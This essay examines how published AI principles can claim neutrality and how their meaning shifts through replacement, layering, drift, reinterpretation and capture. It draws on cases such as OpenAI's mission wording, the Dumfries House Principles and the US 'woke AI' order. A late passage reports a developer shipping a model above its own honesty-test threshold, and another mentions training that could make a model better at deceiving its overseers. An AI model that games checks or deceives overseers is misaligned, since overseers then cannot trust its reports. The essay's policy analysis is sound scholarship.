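# Keeping principles for AI development neutral and stable: ideology, capture and reinterpretation

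## What principles, ideology and capture are

Organizations that build or govern artificial intelligence publish principles that state what they will aim for and what they will refuse to do. Companies, governments and specially convened groups all write them, and often describe them as politically neutral. Sceptics doubt that any principle can be neutral between political camps, or that its meaning will stay the same once its authors have moved on. Lawyers and political scientists have long debated both points, mostly in relation to constitutions and welfare programmes, and much of the useful vocabulary comes from their work.

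While changing its corporate structure, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, assured the public that "Our mission remains the same" (OpenAI, 2025). Yet its nine annual tax filings for 2016 to 2024 contain six different wordings of that mission, which *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) lists by year. The wording has some legal weight because the US tax authority can use it to check whether a charity is keeping to its purpose (Willison, 2026, *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*). In *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, OpenAI explained an earlier rewording by saying that its words and approach "changed to serve the same goal". Ebrahim noticed in *Does AI serve society or shareholders* that the latest version no longer includes the word "safely". Gioino quotes him as expecting that outsiders will struggle to hold the boards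 to a commitment the mission no longer mentions.

Both sides can be right, because a goal as broad as benefiting humanity can stay the same through almost any change of wording. Outsiders therefore learn little from being told that it hasn't changed.

### Principles, standards and the two senses of ideology

A principle is a published statement of what an institution will aim at or refuse to do, meant to guide many later decisions. A standard is a written requirement that lets someone judge whether conduct meets it. The invented principle "we will not deploy unsafe models" is worded as a refusal, but nobody can tell whether a given release broke it until somebody settles what "unsafe" covers. "We will not release a model until two outside laboratories have spent thirty days trying and failing to get a recipe for a nerve agent out of it" is a standard. American lawyers use "standard" in nearly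 the opposite sense, for a flexible test as opposed to a fixed rule, and *Legal Realignment* (Re, 2025) follows that usage.

A principle can be a broad aim, which names a value that people weigh in each case, or a specific threshold, which names a condition that triggers a stated duty. The invented principle looks like a threshold but works as a broad aim.

Whether a principle can be non-ideological depends on which of two senses of "ideology" is meant. In the descriptive sense, an ideology is a connected set of political beliefs that fixes what disputed words such as "safety" or "fairness" mean. A biosecurity specialist will call a model unsafe if it helps a novice grow a pathogen. A civil-rights lawyer will say the same of a model that turns down loan applicants by race, and a defence official may worry most about the model that his own side failed to deploy in time. Each of them needs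 beliefs about which harms count, and who is responsible for them, to apply the word. In this sense, a principle cannot be non-ideological as long as it contains a disputed word, and a principle without one will probably be too narrow to guide much.

In the critical sense, an ideology is a set of beliefs that serves one group's power while appearing natural or neutral. A principle can be free of ideology in this sense, and whether it is depends on the facts about that principle. Even an openly partisan principle is not ideological in this sense, because it is not presented as neutral. Unequal effects don't by themselves make a principle ideological either. Mahoney and Thelen argue in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* that any set of rules has unequal implications for who gets resources. If they are right, practically no rule worth having can be neutral in effect, meaning that it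 helps or burdens all parties equally. Neutrality of justification is a weaker standard, which requires only that named parties who otherwise disagree can accept the reasons for the principle.

Capture happens when the people a principle was meant to restrain, or another group with a stake in it, gain control over what it requires. For example, a sales department that decides which models count as unsafe has captured the safety rule, even if its members sincerely care about safety.

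### Four routes by which a principle changes

In 2005 Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen listed the ways in which institutions change gradually. Mahoney and Thelen adopted the list and added an account of when to expect each kind of change. Their opening case is the British House of Lords. The early Labour Party wanted to abolish it, but instead governments of different parties trimmed its powers in 1911, added life peers in 1958 and removed most of the hereditary members around 2000. No single step looks like a transformation, but over time an aristocratic chamber became a notable defender of civil liberties.

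The four kinds of change in the inventory are displacement (replacement), layering, drift and conversion (reinterpretation). The invented principle can change in any of these ways.

Replacement is the easiest change to see. The company takes down "we will not deploy unsafe models" and publishes "we will deploy models whose benefits outweigh their risks". Replacement can also be gradual. Mahoney and Thelen give the example of market institutions in China and Cuba, which grew up beside state-run ones and drew people away from them. A company could do the same by issuing a "release policy" that its teams find easier to follow, until nobody consults the old principle or notices when it is deleted.

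Layering leaves the original sentence in place and adds new rules around it. One year the company adds that a model counts as safe once it passes the tests in an annex. The next year it lets the chief executive waive the annex for limited releases, and the year after that it defines "limited" as anything short of a worldwide launch. A reader who checks only the original sentence will see no change. In Mahoney and Thelen's example, legislators add vouchers to a school system. The neighbourhood schools remain, but the vouchers may in time undermine them and their local funding. Mahoney and Thelen associate layering with challengers who are too weak to change the original rule. A safety team could also use it to tighten a rule that it cannot rewrite.

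Drift can happen without anyone doing anything. The principle's text and interpretation stay the same, but changing circumstances alter its effect. Suppose "deploy" meant offering a model to customers, and the company's models did nothing of consequence before that point when it wrote the principle. Years later, staff run each new model on the company's own code and servers for months before release. Everyone still reads "deploy" the same way, but much of the danger now arises before the principle applies. Drift is not always innocent. Mahoney and Thelen write that Japan's Liberal Democratic Party kept its dominance partly by neglecting to move parliamentary seats to the cities as the population moved there.

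Reinterpretation changes the accepted meaning of a text without changing its wording. "Unsafe" used to mean capable of serious harm, but the release committee now takes it to mean more dangerous than what competitors already sell. New leaders often cause such changes. At the YMCA, they turned a mainly religious mission into a community organization over many years. Reinterpretation can also make a rule stronger. Congress created the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in 1964 with deliberately weak powers to reach a compromise. Officials and civil-rights groups then brought cases to the courts, whose broad interpretations produced one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. Mahoney and Thelen take that history from the political scientist Robert Lieberman.

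On their account, the likely route depends on whether defenders of the existing rule can veto changes and how much discretion people have in interpreting or enforcing the rule.

| Route | What happens to the text | What else changes | Where Mahoney and Thelen expect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Old text goes, new text comes | The rule itself | Weak veto, little discretion |
| Layering | Old text stays, new rules join it | The setting in which the old rule works | Strong veto, little discretion |
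| Drift | Stays | Circumstances, while nobody updates the rule | Strong veto, wide discretion |
| Reinterpretation | Stays | How people read and apply it | Weak veto, wide discretion |

The reasoning behind the table is that a strong veto stops people from deleting a rule or openly applying it in a new way, but does little against drift, because stopping drift requires a decision to update the rule. A board that can block every edit to "we will not deploy unsafe models" could therefore still see the rule lose its force. Because "unsafe" leaves wide discretion, an observer using the table would look for drift if the board is strong and for reinterpretation if it is weak. The scheme comes from the study of legislatures, pensions and similar institutions, and a company can change its rules faster than a parliament can, with fewer people watching. The scheme is therefore more useful for deciding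 where to look than for predicting what will happen.

Careful drafting can only partly close these routes. The political scientist Jack Knight, as Mahoney and Thelen read him, expects rules to become less ambiguous over time or as people write them down formally. Mahoney and Thelen treat ambiguity as permanent, because no rule is precise enough for every situation and the people who write it cannot foresee how their successors will use it. Franklin Roosevelt, for example, financed US Social Security through workers' contributions to stop populists from expanding it recklessly, and decades later the same device protected it from conservatives who wanted to cut it. Rules also rest on unwritten shared assumptions, and the people who apply them are often not the people who designed them. Mahoney and Thelen's view is more convincing, at least for a word like "unsafe". A precise threshold leaves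 less room for reinterpretation, but it does not prevent drift and it encourages layering.

### Ideological drift

In 1993, the legal scholar Jack Balkin described another kind of change, which he called ideological drift, in which an idea changes political sides as people apply it in new settings. The full term is necessary because drift alone refers to a mechanism, while ideological drift is an outcome that more than one mechanism can produce. Pozen's *Transparency's Ideological Drift* (2018) tests for it by comparing two dates. An idea has drifted if people tend to associate it with policies of one political orientation at the earlier date and substantially with policies of the opposite orientation at the later date. The reversal does not have to be complete.

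Balkin's example is free speech in the United States. Early in the twentieth century, left-liberals tended to argue for wide freedom to speak, while conservatives were more willing to weigh speech against social order. By the end of the century, many left-liberals favoured weighing speech against other interests in disputes over sexual harassment and campaign finance, and many conservatives had adopted the absolutist argument for free speech and used it against economic regulation.

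Pozen gives two reasons why this happens. First, the world can change around an idea whose content looks stable. When Justice Harlan wrote in 1896 that the US Constitution is "color-blind", he was attacking legal segregation. A century later, after legal segregation had ended, opponents of affirmative action quoted the same words. Second, people can contest the idea and give it new content, often because its early advocates succeeded with it. These two processes are closely related to drift and reinterpretation.

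Sunstein, in *The Left and the Right, Consistent on Free Speech*, calls the simple story that the two sides switched places on free speech "mostly wrong", and notes that the defining legal battles of the 1950s to early 1970s tended to involve political dissenters. The objection has force. A liberal who always cared most about protecting dissenters could defend a communist's pamphlet in 1955 and a cap on campaign spending in 1995 without changing her mind, because the kind of speech in dispute had changed. Anyone who suspects ideological drift therefore has to check that the early and late cases are comparable.

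The invented principle could change in the same way. Suppose that campaigners first use "we will not deploy unsafe models" to restrain the largest companies. Ten years later, those companies cite it when they ask the government to forbid small rivals from giving their models away, arguing that nobody can recall a model once the public has downloaded it. The argument may be correct, but a principle first used to restrain the largest companies now helps them against their rivals.

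This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. In *Sour Grapes, The Supreme Court, and Ideological Drift*, Coan quotes Balkin on the sincere person who goes through it. She may believe that she has changed her mind, that she now better understands what she always thought, or that her views stayed the same while others misunderstood her. "But in no case is she an opportunist", Balkin writes. Coan adds that groups also shift because younger people with different commitments replace older ones, and because people pass on the arguments that suit them. A profession can therefore reverse its position even though few of its members reverse theirs.

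Re objects to the word "drift" because it suggests that ideas move on their own "when in fact groups of people use ideas strategically". He argues that legal movements favour discretion when they are in power and constraint when they are not. US conservatives long defended judicial deference to government agencies, but in 2024 the Supreme Court's six conservatives overruled that doctrine over the dissent of its three liberals. *The First Amendment Adrift?*, by Chen, reports a harsher version from free-speech scholars, some of whom say that conservatives have "hijacked" the principle. Re is right that people always cause the change, but that doesn't make them insincere. Motive is therefore a poor place to begin an inquiry, especially since Coan thinks conscious bad faith is "probably unprovable" in the dispute he discusses.

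### Telling adaptation, error and capture apart

Pozen's own subject, US laws that open government records, shows that capture can be just one of several causes of a change. These laws began as a progressive cause and came to serve people who wanted less government. Pozen counts corporate capture of the laws among the reasons, along with new technology and the growth of national-security secrecy, but he suspects that the most fundamental reason was diminishing returns: as public bodies became more open, each further demand burdened them more and achieved less.

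A change in what a principle requires may be honest adaptation, honest error or capture. In honest adaptation, the people responsible for the principle change its text or interpretation so that it keeps serving its purpose under new facts. In honest error, they believe they are serving that purpose but are wrong about the facts or the reasoning. The categories can overlap, since a captured committee will sometimes reach a sound decision.

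The release committee that now reads "unsafe" as "more dangerous than what competitors already sell" may have adapted the principle, made an error or been captured. There is a respectable case for the new reading, because withholding a model protects nobody if an equally dangerous one is already on sale. The evidence favours adaptation if the committee wrote that argument down months before any particular launch depended on it, and has since used the same reading to hold back a profitable model that was more dangerous than those on the market. It looks like error if the committee overlooked how risk grows with the number of companies selling such models, then withdrew the reading and delayed a launch when an outside evaluator pointed this out. The evidence would suggest capture if the head of sales joined the committee in March, the new reading appeared in the week of a launch in April, and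 the committee found a different reason for the same release when the evaluator's objection defeated that reading.

The response to correction is probably the most informative of these signs, because it is hard to fake. The direction of a series of changes also helps, since honest mistakes should sometimes hurt the company and captured readings rarely will. However, a blind spot shared by everyone at the company can also push every mistake the same way. Who gained from a change is weak evidence by itself, because somebody gains from nearly every change, including adaptations.

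All this evidence is easier to gather if the keepers prepared for it by setting fixed test cases, which are concrete cases they decide when they adopt a principle and judge again later to see whether its meaning has changed. The evidence is harder to gather after moralization, when people have come to treat a practical question as a matter of right and wrong on which compromise is shameful. They may then form a moral hierarchy, ranking people or organizations by how committed to the principle they seem, and a colleague who reports an error risks losing her place in it.

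These distinctions apply to several AI documents. OpenAI's mission statement is a broad aim in a single sentence, while the company's Model Spec describes how it wants its models to behave. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. This is a safety framework, a company's published policy tying dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. Anyone who has to write, keep or judge such a document must first decide what it can be neutral about. They must then word it, choose who interprets it, keep it separate from group loyalty, hold to it under pressure, notice when its meaning has changed, and amend it.

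## Deciding what a principle can be neutral about

A company that calls its principle neutral may mean that it did not design the principle to favour anyone (neutrality of aim), or it may be claiming neutrality of justification or of effect. Each claim needs its own evidence, and people who confuse them end up arguing about different things. For example, a safety team can be right that it never meant to hurt start-ups even if a founder is also right that the rule is bankrupting his company.

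In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of aim from neutrality of effect. He thought a just state could avoid designing its institutions to favour one religion or philosophy, but that those institutions would still influence which ones win followers. He therefore gave up neutrality of effect as impracticable.

### Testing the three claims

Suppose a rule required every AI developer to pay an outside laboratory to check whether a new model helps people make biological weapons. One could test the rule's aim by looking at how its drafters chose between alternatives. If they accept results from only two laboratories, and the company that proposed the rule already has contracts with both, the aim looks doubtful. One could also ask whether the drafters would still want the rule if it burdened their own side most. But aims are partly private, and a published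 text is poor evidence of them.

It is easier to test whether a rule's justification is neutral, provided the drafter names the parties who should be able to accept it. A libertarian founder, a trade unionist and a Catholic bishop can all accept that instructions for making a plague should be hard to get, but they will not all accept that the rule matters because humanity must survive to settle other planets. A biologist may reject the rule because she thinks the models add nothing to a textbook. Her objection may well defeat the rule, but it is about a fact and does not affect whether the reasons for the rule are neutral.

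A rule's effects on different firms can be calculated. Suppose the testing and paperwork cost $5 million a year. A firm with $50 billion in revenue pays 0.01% of it, while a firm with $50 million pays 10%. If the smaller firm's profit margin is below 10%, the rule makes it lose money. This is why critics say safety rules protect incumbents. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The White House used a similar argument against differing state laws. GovWin IQ's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation* quotes an order saying that these laws make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups".

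The usual reply is to exempt small firms. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, puts its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a very large model and earn more than $500 million a year. Anthropic supported the law. An exemption like this removes the small firm's 10% burden, and a company that backs one is harder to accuse of using the rule against start-ups.

But it does not make the effect neutral. If the invented rule had the same revenue threshold, a firm earning $499 million would pay nothing and one earning $501 million would pay about 1%. A small firm can also build a dangerous model, which the exemption would leave untested. Charging everyone 0.01% of revenue would raise $5,000 from the small firm, too little for much laboratory time, so someone else would have to pay the rest. A drafter should say who bears the cost and defend that choice, without calling the rule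 neutral.

### Agreeing without a shared philosophy

Neutrality of justification is the claim worth pursuing, and Rawls gave the most demanding account of it. In what he called an overlapping consensus, people with different religions and philosophies endorse the same political principles, each for their own moral reasons. He contrasted this with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps only while it lacks the power to do better. Suppose two AI companies delay dangerous models only because each fears falling behind the other in public esteem. If one gains a commanding lead, it will drop the practice, whereas in an overlapping consensus it would continue for its own moral reasons.

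A drafter who claims an overlapping consensus is therefore claiming that each named group has its own reasons for the principle and would keep it after winning. That is a strong claim to make about companies in a race. Rawls also counted only "reasonable" doctrines, roughly those whose followers will offer others fair terms and accept that sincere people disagree. Critics have long complained that whoever decides which doctrines are reasonable has already settled much of the argument. Naming the groups doesn't remove this problem, but it shows readers who was left out.

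Sunstein asked for less, observing in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that people often agree on what to do without agreeing why. Someone who wants to protect an endangered species because it may yield medicines can vote for the same law as someone who wants to protect it because God made it. Sunstein also noted that people can share an abstract principle but disagree about how it applies, as when people who all oppose murder disagree about abortion.

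Most published AI principles are of this reverse kind, in which the parties agree on a general statement but not on how to apply it. People sign on to "AI should be fair" because it leaves the hard cases open. Sunstein's more useful form of agreement supports a narrower claim, that these parties agreed on these decisions. It gives no assurance about the next decision, because the parties never agreed on a reason that could be applied to it.

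*Bridging the gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) proposed such agreements for AI policy, where researchers who study present harms and those who study more advanced future systems often work apart. It suggested protecting public discourse from AI manipulation as a joint project. People worried about this year's election can support that, as can people who fear that a misinformed public will handle far more powerful systems badly. Such agreements are probably most useful for projects with an end date. A permanent principle will eventually apply to a case where the two groups' reasons lead to different conclusions, such as whether to require a costly safeguard that would matter only for systems that don't exist yet.

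In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie explained why some of these disputes never end. He described words such as "democracy" and "art" as terms of praise for a complex achievement whose parts people can weigh differently. Each side knows that others use the word differently and defends its own use with real arguments. Gallie added that the rivals must look back to a shared exemplar, because without one they may be talking about different things.

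That condition is useful for a word like "safety". A biosecurity specialist who worries about pathogens and a civil-rights lawyer who worries about loan decisions may have no exemplar in common. If so, they share little beyond the word, and two separate principles would serve them better than one compromise. Where the concept really is contested, a drafter can claim to have chosen a defensible reading, and should state which one, but can't claim it is the neutral reading while the argument is still going on.

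### How convened groups reached consensus

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, brought more than a hundred researchers and others to Asilomar in California. The organizers collected candidate principles from earlier reports, revised them after a survey and small-group discussions, and kept the 23 that at least 90% of the attendees supported.

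The attendees voted on each principle separately, so the 90% threshold didn't require near-unanimity on the whole list. With 100 voters, ten could reject any one principle without removing it, which allows 230 rejections across the list. Every voter could have rejected two principles and all 23 would still have passed. The vote also measured agreement only among the people the institute had invited. One principle is at least candid about disagreement. It begins "There being no consensus", and the advice that follows is to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI while the disagreement lasts.

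Two years later, *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) compared 84 documents from companies, governments and other bodies. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84. The documents also differed on what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to carry them out, so the counts show a common vocabulary rather than a common policy. African and Latin American bodies had written few or none of the documents. Computer Weekly's *Digital Ethics Summit 2024* reports that delegates at an industry summit in December 2024 still found most such frameworks too "high level and vague".

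Organizers can also protect agreement by keeping divisive subjects off the agenda. St George's House, a conference centre at Windsor Castle, "consciously omitted" both existential risk and bias from the discussion framework for a consultation in October 2023 (St George's House, *AI*, 2023). Those are the main concerns of the two camps that Stix and Maas hoped to bring together. Leaving both out was even-handed and probably made the two days calmer, but it also means the participants' agreement is no evidence about either subject. The organizers disclosed the omission, which many conveners do not.

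### The Dumfries House Principles

The most prominent recent attempt came from Britain. In September 2026 King Charles III invited people from technology companies, government and civil society to Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that works on transatlantic relations, then ran "further confidential discussions" (*Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI*, 2026). The foundation published ten principles on 4 December at a Buckingham Palace reception.

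The principles' headings, which appear in full in Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), range from "AI must serve human beings and the environment" to expanding education for the young and the disadvantaged. The more specific "practical implications" under them include giving people a way to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most consequential decisions in health, justice, education and security. Humans must still make the decisions to kill, to convict, or to deny someone care or liberty, not just approve them as a formality, according to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026). The drafters also want international agreement on red lines covering biological weapons, AI that replicates itself and attacks on critical systems.

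The principles on the list differ a good deal in how neutral their justifications are. Almost anyone can accept that AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design", because each reader can decide what those words mean. But someone who thinks that advanced AI should not be built, or that the technology is overrated, cannot accept that "AI is an essential engine of human progress". The rule on killing is specific enough to have opponents, such as an officer who wants drones to choose targets when the enemy jams their radio link. "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" presents a disputed policy as obvious. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, attended the September meeting and argued that safe deployment was each company's own responsibility rather than a matter for a coordinated pause. "Prudence" can describe both his position and that of someone who wants the pause.

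The participants' reasons look like the beginnings of an overlapping consensus. The King connects the project with his idea of "harmony" between society and the natural world, according to the Associated Press report *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (ABC News, 2026). Writing for his foundation, D'Cruz (2026) stresses the "wisdom of the natural world" in *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published*. George Osborne, who leads OpenAI's work with governments, spoke of economic growth and national security. LBC's *King warns ‘little time to lose’ to protect humanity from AI threats* names the head of the investment firm Blackstone and the Vatican's ambassador among the guests. Their attendance at a reception doesn't show whether any of them would keep to the principles after gaining an advantage over the others, and this remains unknown.

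The confidential drafting hides more than the general wording does. The King thanked the participants for listening despite "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement", but outsiders can't tell what they disagreed about. Anyone interpreting the text in 2030 will have no record of which proposals the drafters considered and dropped, so they will struggle to tell whether a new reading of "prudence" departs from the old one. Ditchley did openly set some questions aside, including AI's "ultimate form".

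Reports differ on whether the companies signed. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* refers to "signatories" and cites the BBC. LBC says the companies agreed to the principles. The Reuters report in The Straits Times, *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), says they helped develop the text but doesn't mention signatures. Freedom Bunker, an obscure site that names no author for its article, says no company formally signed. It adds that royal sources told the PA news agency that the companies showed voluntary support by helping to draft the principles and attending the reception.

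Probably nobody signed the Dumfries House Principles. Ditchley's announcement names companies whose people contributed but lists no signatories, and Ditchley would have had good reason to announce signatures from OpenAI and Nvidia if it had them. The strongest company endorsement in the announcement is Osborne's "We welcome the Dumfries House Principles", which commits OpenAI to very little.

Asking for a formal signature tends to bring objections into the open. In February 2025 the British government declined to sign a declaration at the Paris AI summit that called for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. It cited national security and "global governance", although dozens of other countries had signed (Full Fact, *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility*, 2025). The public would have learned more if each company had been asked to sign, or to list the principles it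 rejected, than it did from the reception.

### The US order on "woke AI"

Governments can also require neutrality in the AI models they buy. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Trump, 2025), an executive order of 23 July 2025, directs federal agencies to buy only large language models (the systems behind chatbots) that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to be truthful, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate their answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's output unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. The summary in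 AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* also notes exceptions for national-security systems.

The general part of this definition has a good claim to neutrality of justification, because a Democrat and a Republican can both object to a supplier that secretly builds its politics into a government tool. The example undermines that claim. Trump's order calls DEI one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies and names no counterpart on the right. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that he condemned "woke Marxist lunacy" when he announced the order. If a later president changed only "DEI" to "Christian nationalism", few of the order's supporters would still call the definition neutral.

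Supporters can defend the aim of Trump's order well, but its definition of neutrality isn't neutral. Trump was responding to actual failures, including an image generator that changed the race of historical figures, and lawmakers often name the abuse that prompted a rule. He also wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market, and he limited the order to the government's own purchases. Still, a supplier reading the definition learns which political error will lose it a contract and can only guess about the others. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) has the same emphasis and uses DEI as its example of bias. This comes close to ideology in the critical sense, since one side's list of errors appears under the heading of neutrality.

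The purchasing guidance followed on 11 December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) leaves "woke" out of its title but restates the order's purpose and both principles. The memo relies on disclosure by suppliers, as Kraus (2025) explains in *OMB Releases Guidance on Trump’s ‘Woke AI’ Executive Order*. Suppliers must also measure political bias in their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. Hickok (2026) objected in the legal publication Lawfare that the guidance lets suppliers evaluate themselves and hardly scrutinizes existing contracts. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, lists the memo as taking effect on 11 March 2026 and expiring on 11 December 2027.

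Self-evaluation matters here because the order prohibits only intentional encoding. A developer whose model leans one way by accident has not broken that rule, and the developer has most of the evidence about its own intent.

### Whether a trained model can be politically neutral

Developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that such training must produce a left-leaning model. In his view, harmlessness involves harm avoidance, inclusivity and fairness, which are progressive commitments, and honesty involves respect for evidence, which right-wing ideologies conflict with more often. He concludes that researchers who treat the lean as a defect are in effect arguing against the training goals.

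Some experimental evidence supports part of this. Fulay and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, on collections of true and false statements. These reward models tended to score left-leaning political statements higher than right-leaning ones. The gap was largest on subjects such as climate, energy and labour unions, and smallest, or even reversed, on taxes and the death penalty.

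That unevenness counts against "inevitability", as does the highly contested meaning of "harm". A conservative who regards abortion or lenient sentencing as a grave harm could write a harmlessness guide that would produce a very different model. Hagendorff's argument works better as a description of the guides that companies have written. The argument does identify a real conflict within the US order, because a model that becomes more truthful about the climate may look less neutral to many voters.

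How neutral a model appears also depends on what the researchers count. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (*Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, 2025) had about 10,000 Americans judge the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. Respondents saw nearly all the models as leaning left on 18 of the questions, and both Democrats and Republicans perceived a lean. When the researchers prompted the models to be neutral, respondents saw less of a lean.

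Anthropic instead measured whether models help equally well with opposing political requests. For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), it gave models 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay supporting a policy and one for an essay opposing it, and had a Claude model grade the responses for even-handedness. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. A model can do well on this test and still look slanted to voters if it writes both essays with equal care but answers direct questions the way one party prefers. The scores are for 2025 models, so they are a poor guide to current products, but developers still face the choice between measuring equal help and measuring how slanted a model looks to voters.

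In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher and colleagues (2025) accept that no model can be fully neutral, because its data, its design and its users' perceptions are all biased. They borrow the idea that neutrality comes in degrees from the philosopher Joseph Raz, and propose eight ways to approximate it. A model can decline a question, set out the range of reasonable views (roughly what Wikipedia's neutrality rule asks of editors) or disclose its lean. At the largest scale, a market with many different models can offer more variety than any single model. Each option has drawbacks. Refusals are unhelpful, somebody has to decide which views are reasonable, and variety does little for a citizen whose tax office uses only one model. If a developer says which approximation it uses, and for which questions, others can at least check that claim.

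### Objections from the left and from the right

In *The TESCREAL bundle*, Gebru and Torres (2024) attack the philosophy behind much AI safety work. Their acronym covers seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that protecting the far future is a key moral priority). They trace the ambition to build artificial general intelligence back through these movements to twentieth-century eugenics. They also argue that companies use "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to escape accountability for harming marginalized people now.

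Their best argument, which does not depend on the history, is that engineers test a bridge or a drug against a defined use. A system meant to do anything has no defined use, so nobody can test it properly, and a promise to build it "safely" assumes that someone should build it, which is the point in dispute. A safety principle that begins from this promise is not neutral towards people who want only systems with specific purposes. The statement "AI is an essential engine of human progress" is not neutral towards them for the same reason.

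Defenders of AI safety reply that the origin of an idea does not determine whether it is true, and that a person needs no theory about the far future to want to prevent a plague next year. This reply is strong for principles about specific dangers, but much weaker for a company's mission to build general intelligence, which depends on a disputed view of progress. A drafter can therefore justify each safeguard by the harm it would prevent to people alive today, and leave the company's hopes for civilization out of the text.

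Conservative critics object instead to Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the values it wants its model to have. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complained in March 2026 that it builds the company's own policy preferences into the model. The objection is easy to understand given who wrote the document. Anthropic credits the philosopher Amanda Askell as the main author, and the contributors include Joe Carlsmith and Holden Karnofsky, who both came from a foundation close to effective altruism. None of them was elected. People with similar educations and friends may share a sense of which opinions are extreme and which are common sense, so they can sincerely try to be fair and still miss the errors they have in common.

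Anthropic can point to the text of its constitution, which asks that Claude be "rightly seen as fair and trustworthy by people across the political spectrum" and that it generally keep its opinions on divisive political questions to itself. Any group of authors would have blind spots, including a group of conservatives. Because the constitution is public, opponents can quote it against the company, which they could not do with private training instructions. The even-handedness scores are a weaker defense, since Anthropic designed the test and its own model did the grading. But the company released the test, so a conservative critic can add questions he thinks it left out, choose a different grader and run it again.

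## Choosing between broad aims and specific thresholds

After deciding what a principle can be neutral about, a drafter must decide how precisely to word it. A broad aim is hard to violate because almost any conduct can count as pursuing it. A specific threshold is easier to violate, but a company can meet it without serving its purpose, new technology can make it obsolete, and people can dispute which cases it covers.

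### How each wording fails

Many AI companies promise to "align" their models. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three things researchers mean by this. A model may be aligned if it reliably does what its developers intend, if it doesn't create or worsen harmful social trends, or if it doesn't pursue goals of its own that could lead it to take control from people. Suppose a company trains its model to make fewer things up. That helps with the first aim and probably the second, since the model will spread less misinformation. Someone worried about the third may object because the training also makes the model more competent, including at deceiving its overseers. The company could therefore keep a promise to "align our models" either by doing this work or by holding it back.

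A threshold at least gives outsiders something to check. In August 2025 xAI, which makes the Grok models, published a safety framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. A week later it released a coding model that, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. (Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but she also describes it as just below the limit, which is true only if it is a lying rate.) The score doesn't prove that xAI tuned the model to pass, but it does show that a model can pass while lying almost half the time.

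Thresholds also go out of date. OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, but it left the rules for Critical models largely unwritten. OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards such a model would need, so it undertook to halt development at that level until it had, and expected to update the document first. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company paused its largest planned training run while it strengthened safeguards and prepared another version of the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

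The same framework has a good defence against one kind of drift. Its High threshold for biology compares the model's help with that of the tools available to a novice in 2021. If OpenAI had written "more help than other available tools", the threshold would have loosened every time a competitor released a better model.

### The clear core and the doubtful margin

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in 1958 why no wording of a rule can prevent every dispute. He imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but people could disagree about a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart called the plain cases the core of a word's meaning and the doubtful ones its penumbra. A dictionary won't settle the doubtful cases, so somebody has to decide whether the rule should cover them.

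A standard might forbid releasing a model until two outside laboratories have spent thirty days trying and failing to get a nerve-agent recipe out of it. "Two" and "thirty days" leave little to argue about. "Release" plainly covers a public launch, but it may or may not cover a trial at fifty universities. "Recipe" plainly covers complete instructions, but perhaps not instructions that omit one temperature. "Unsafe" also has clear cases, but far fewer of them. Aims and thresholds therefore differ in degree, and a single vague word can leave a threshold as open to interpretation as an aim.

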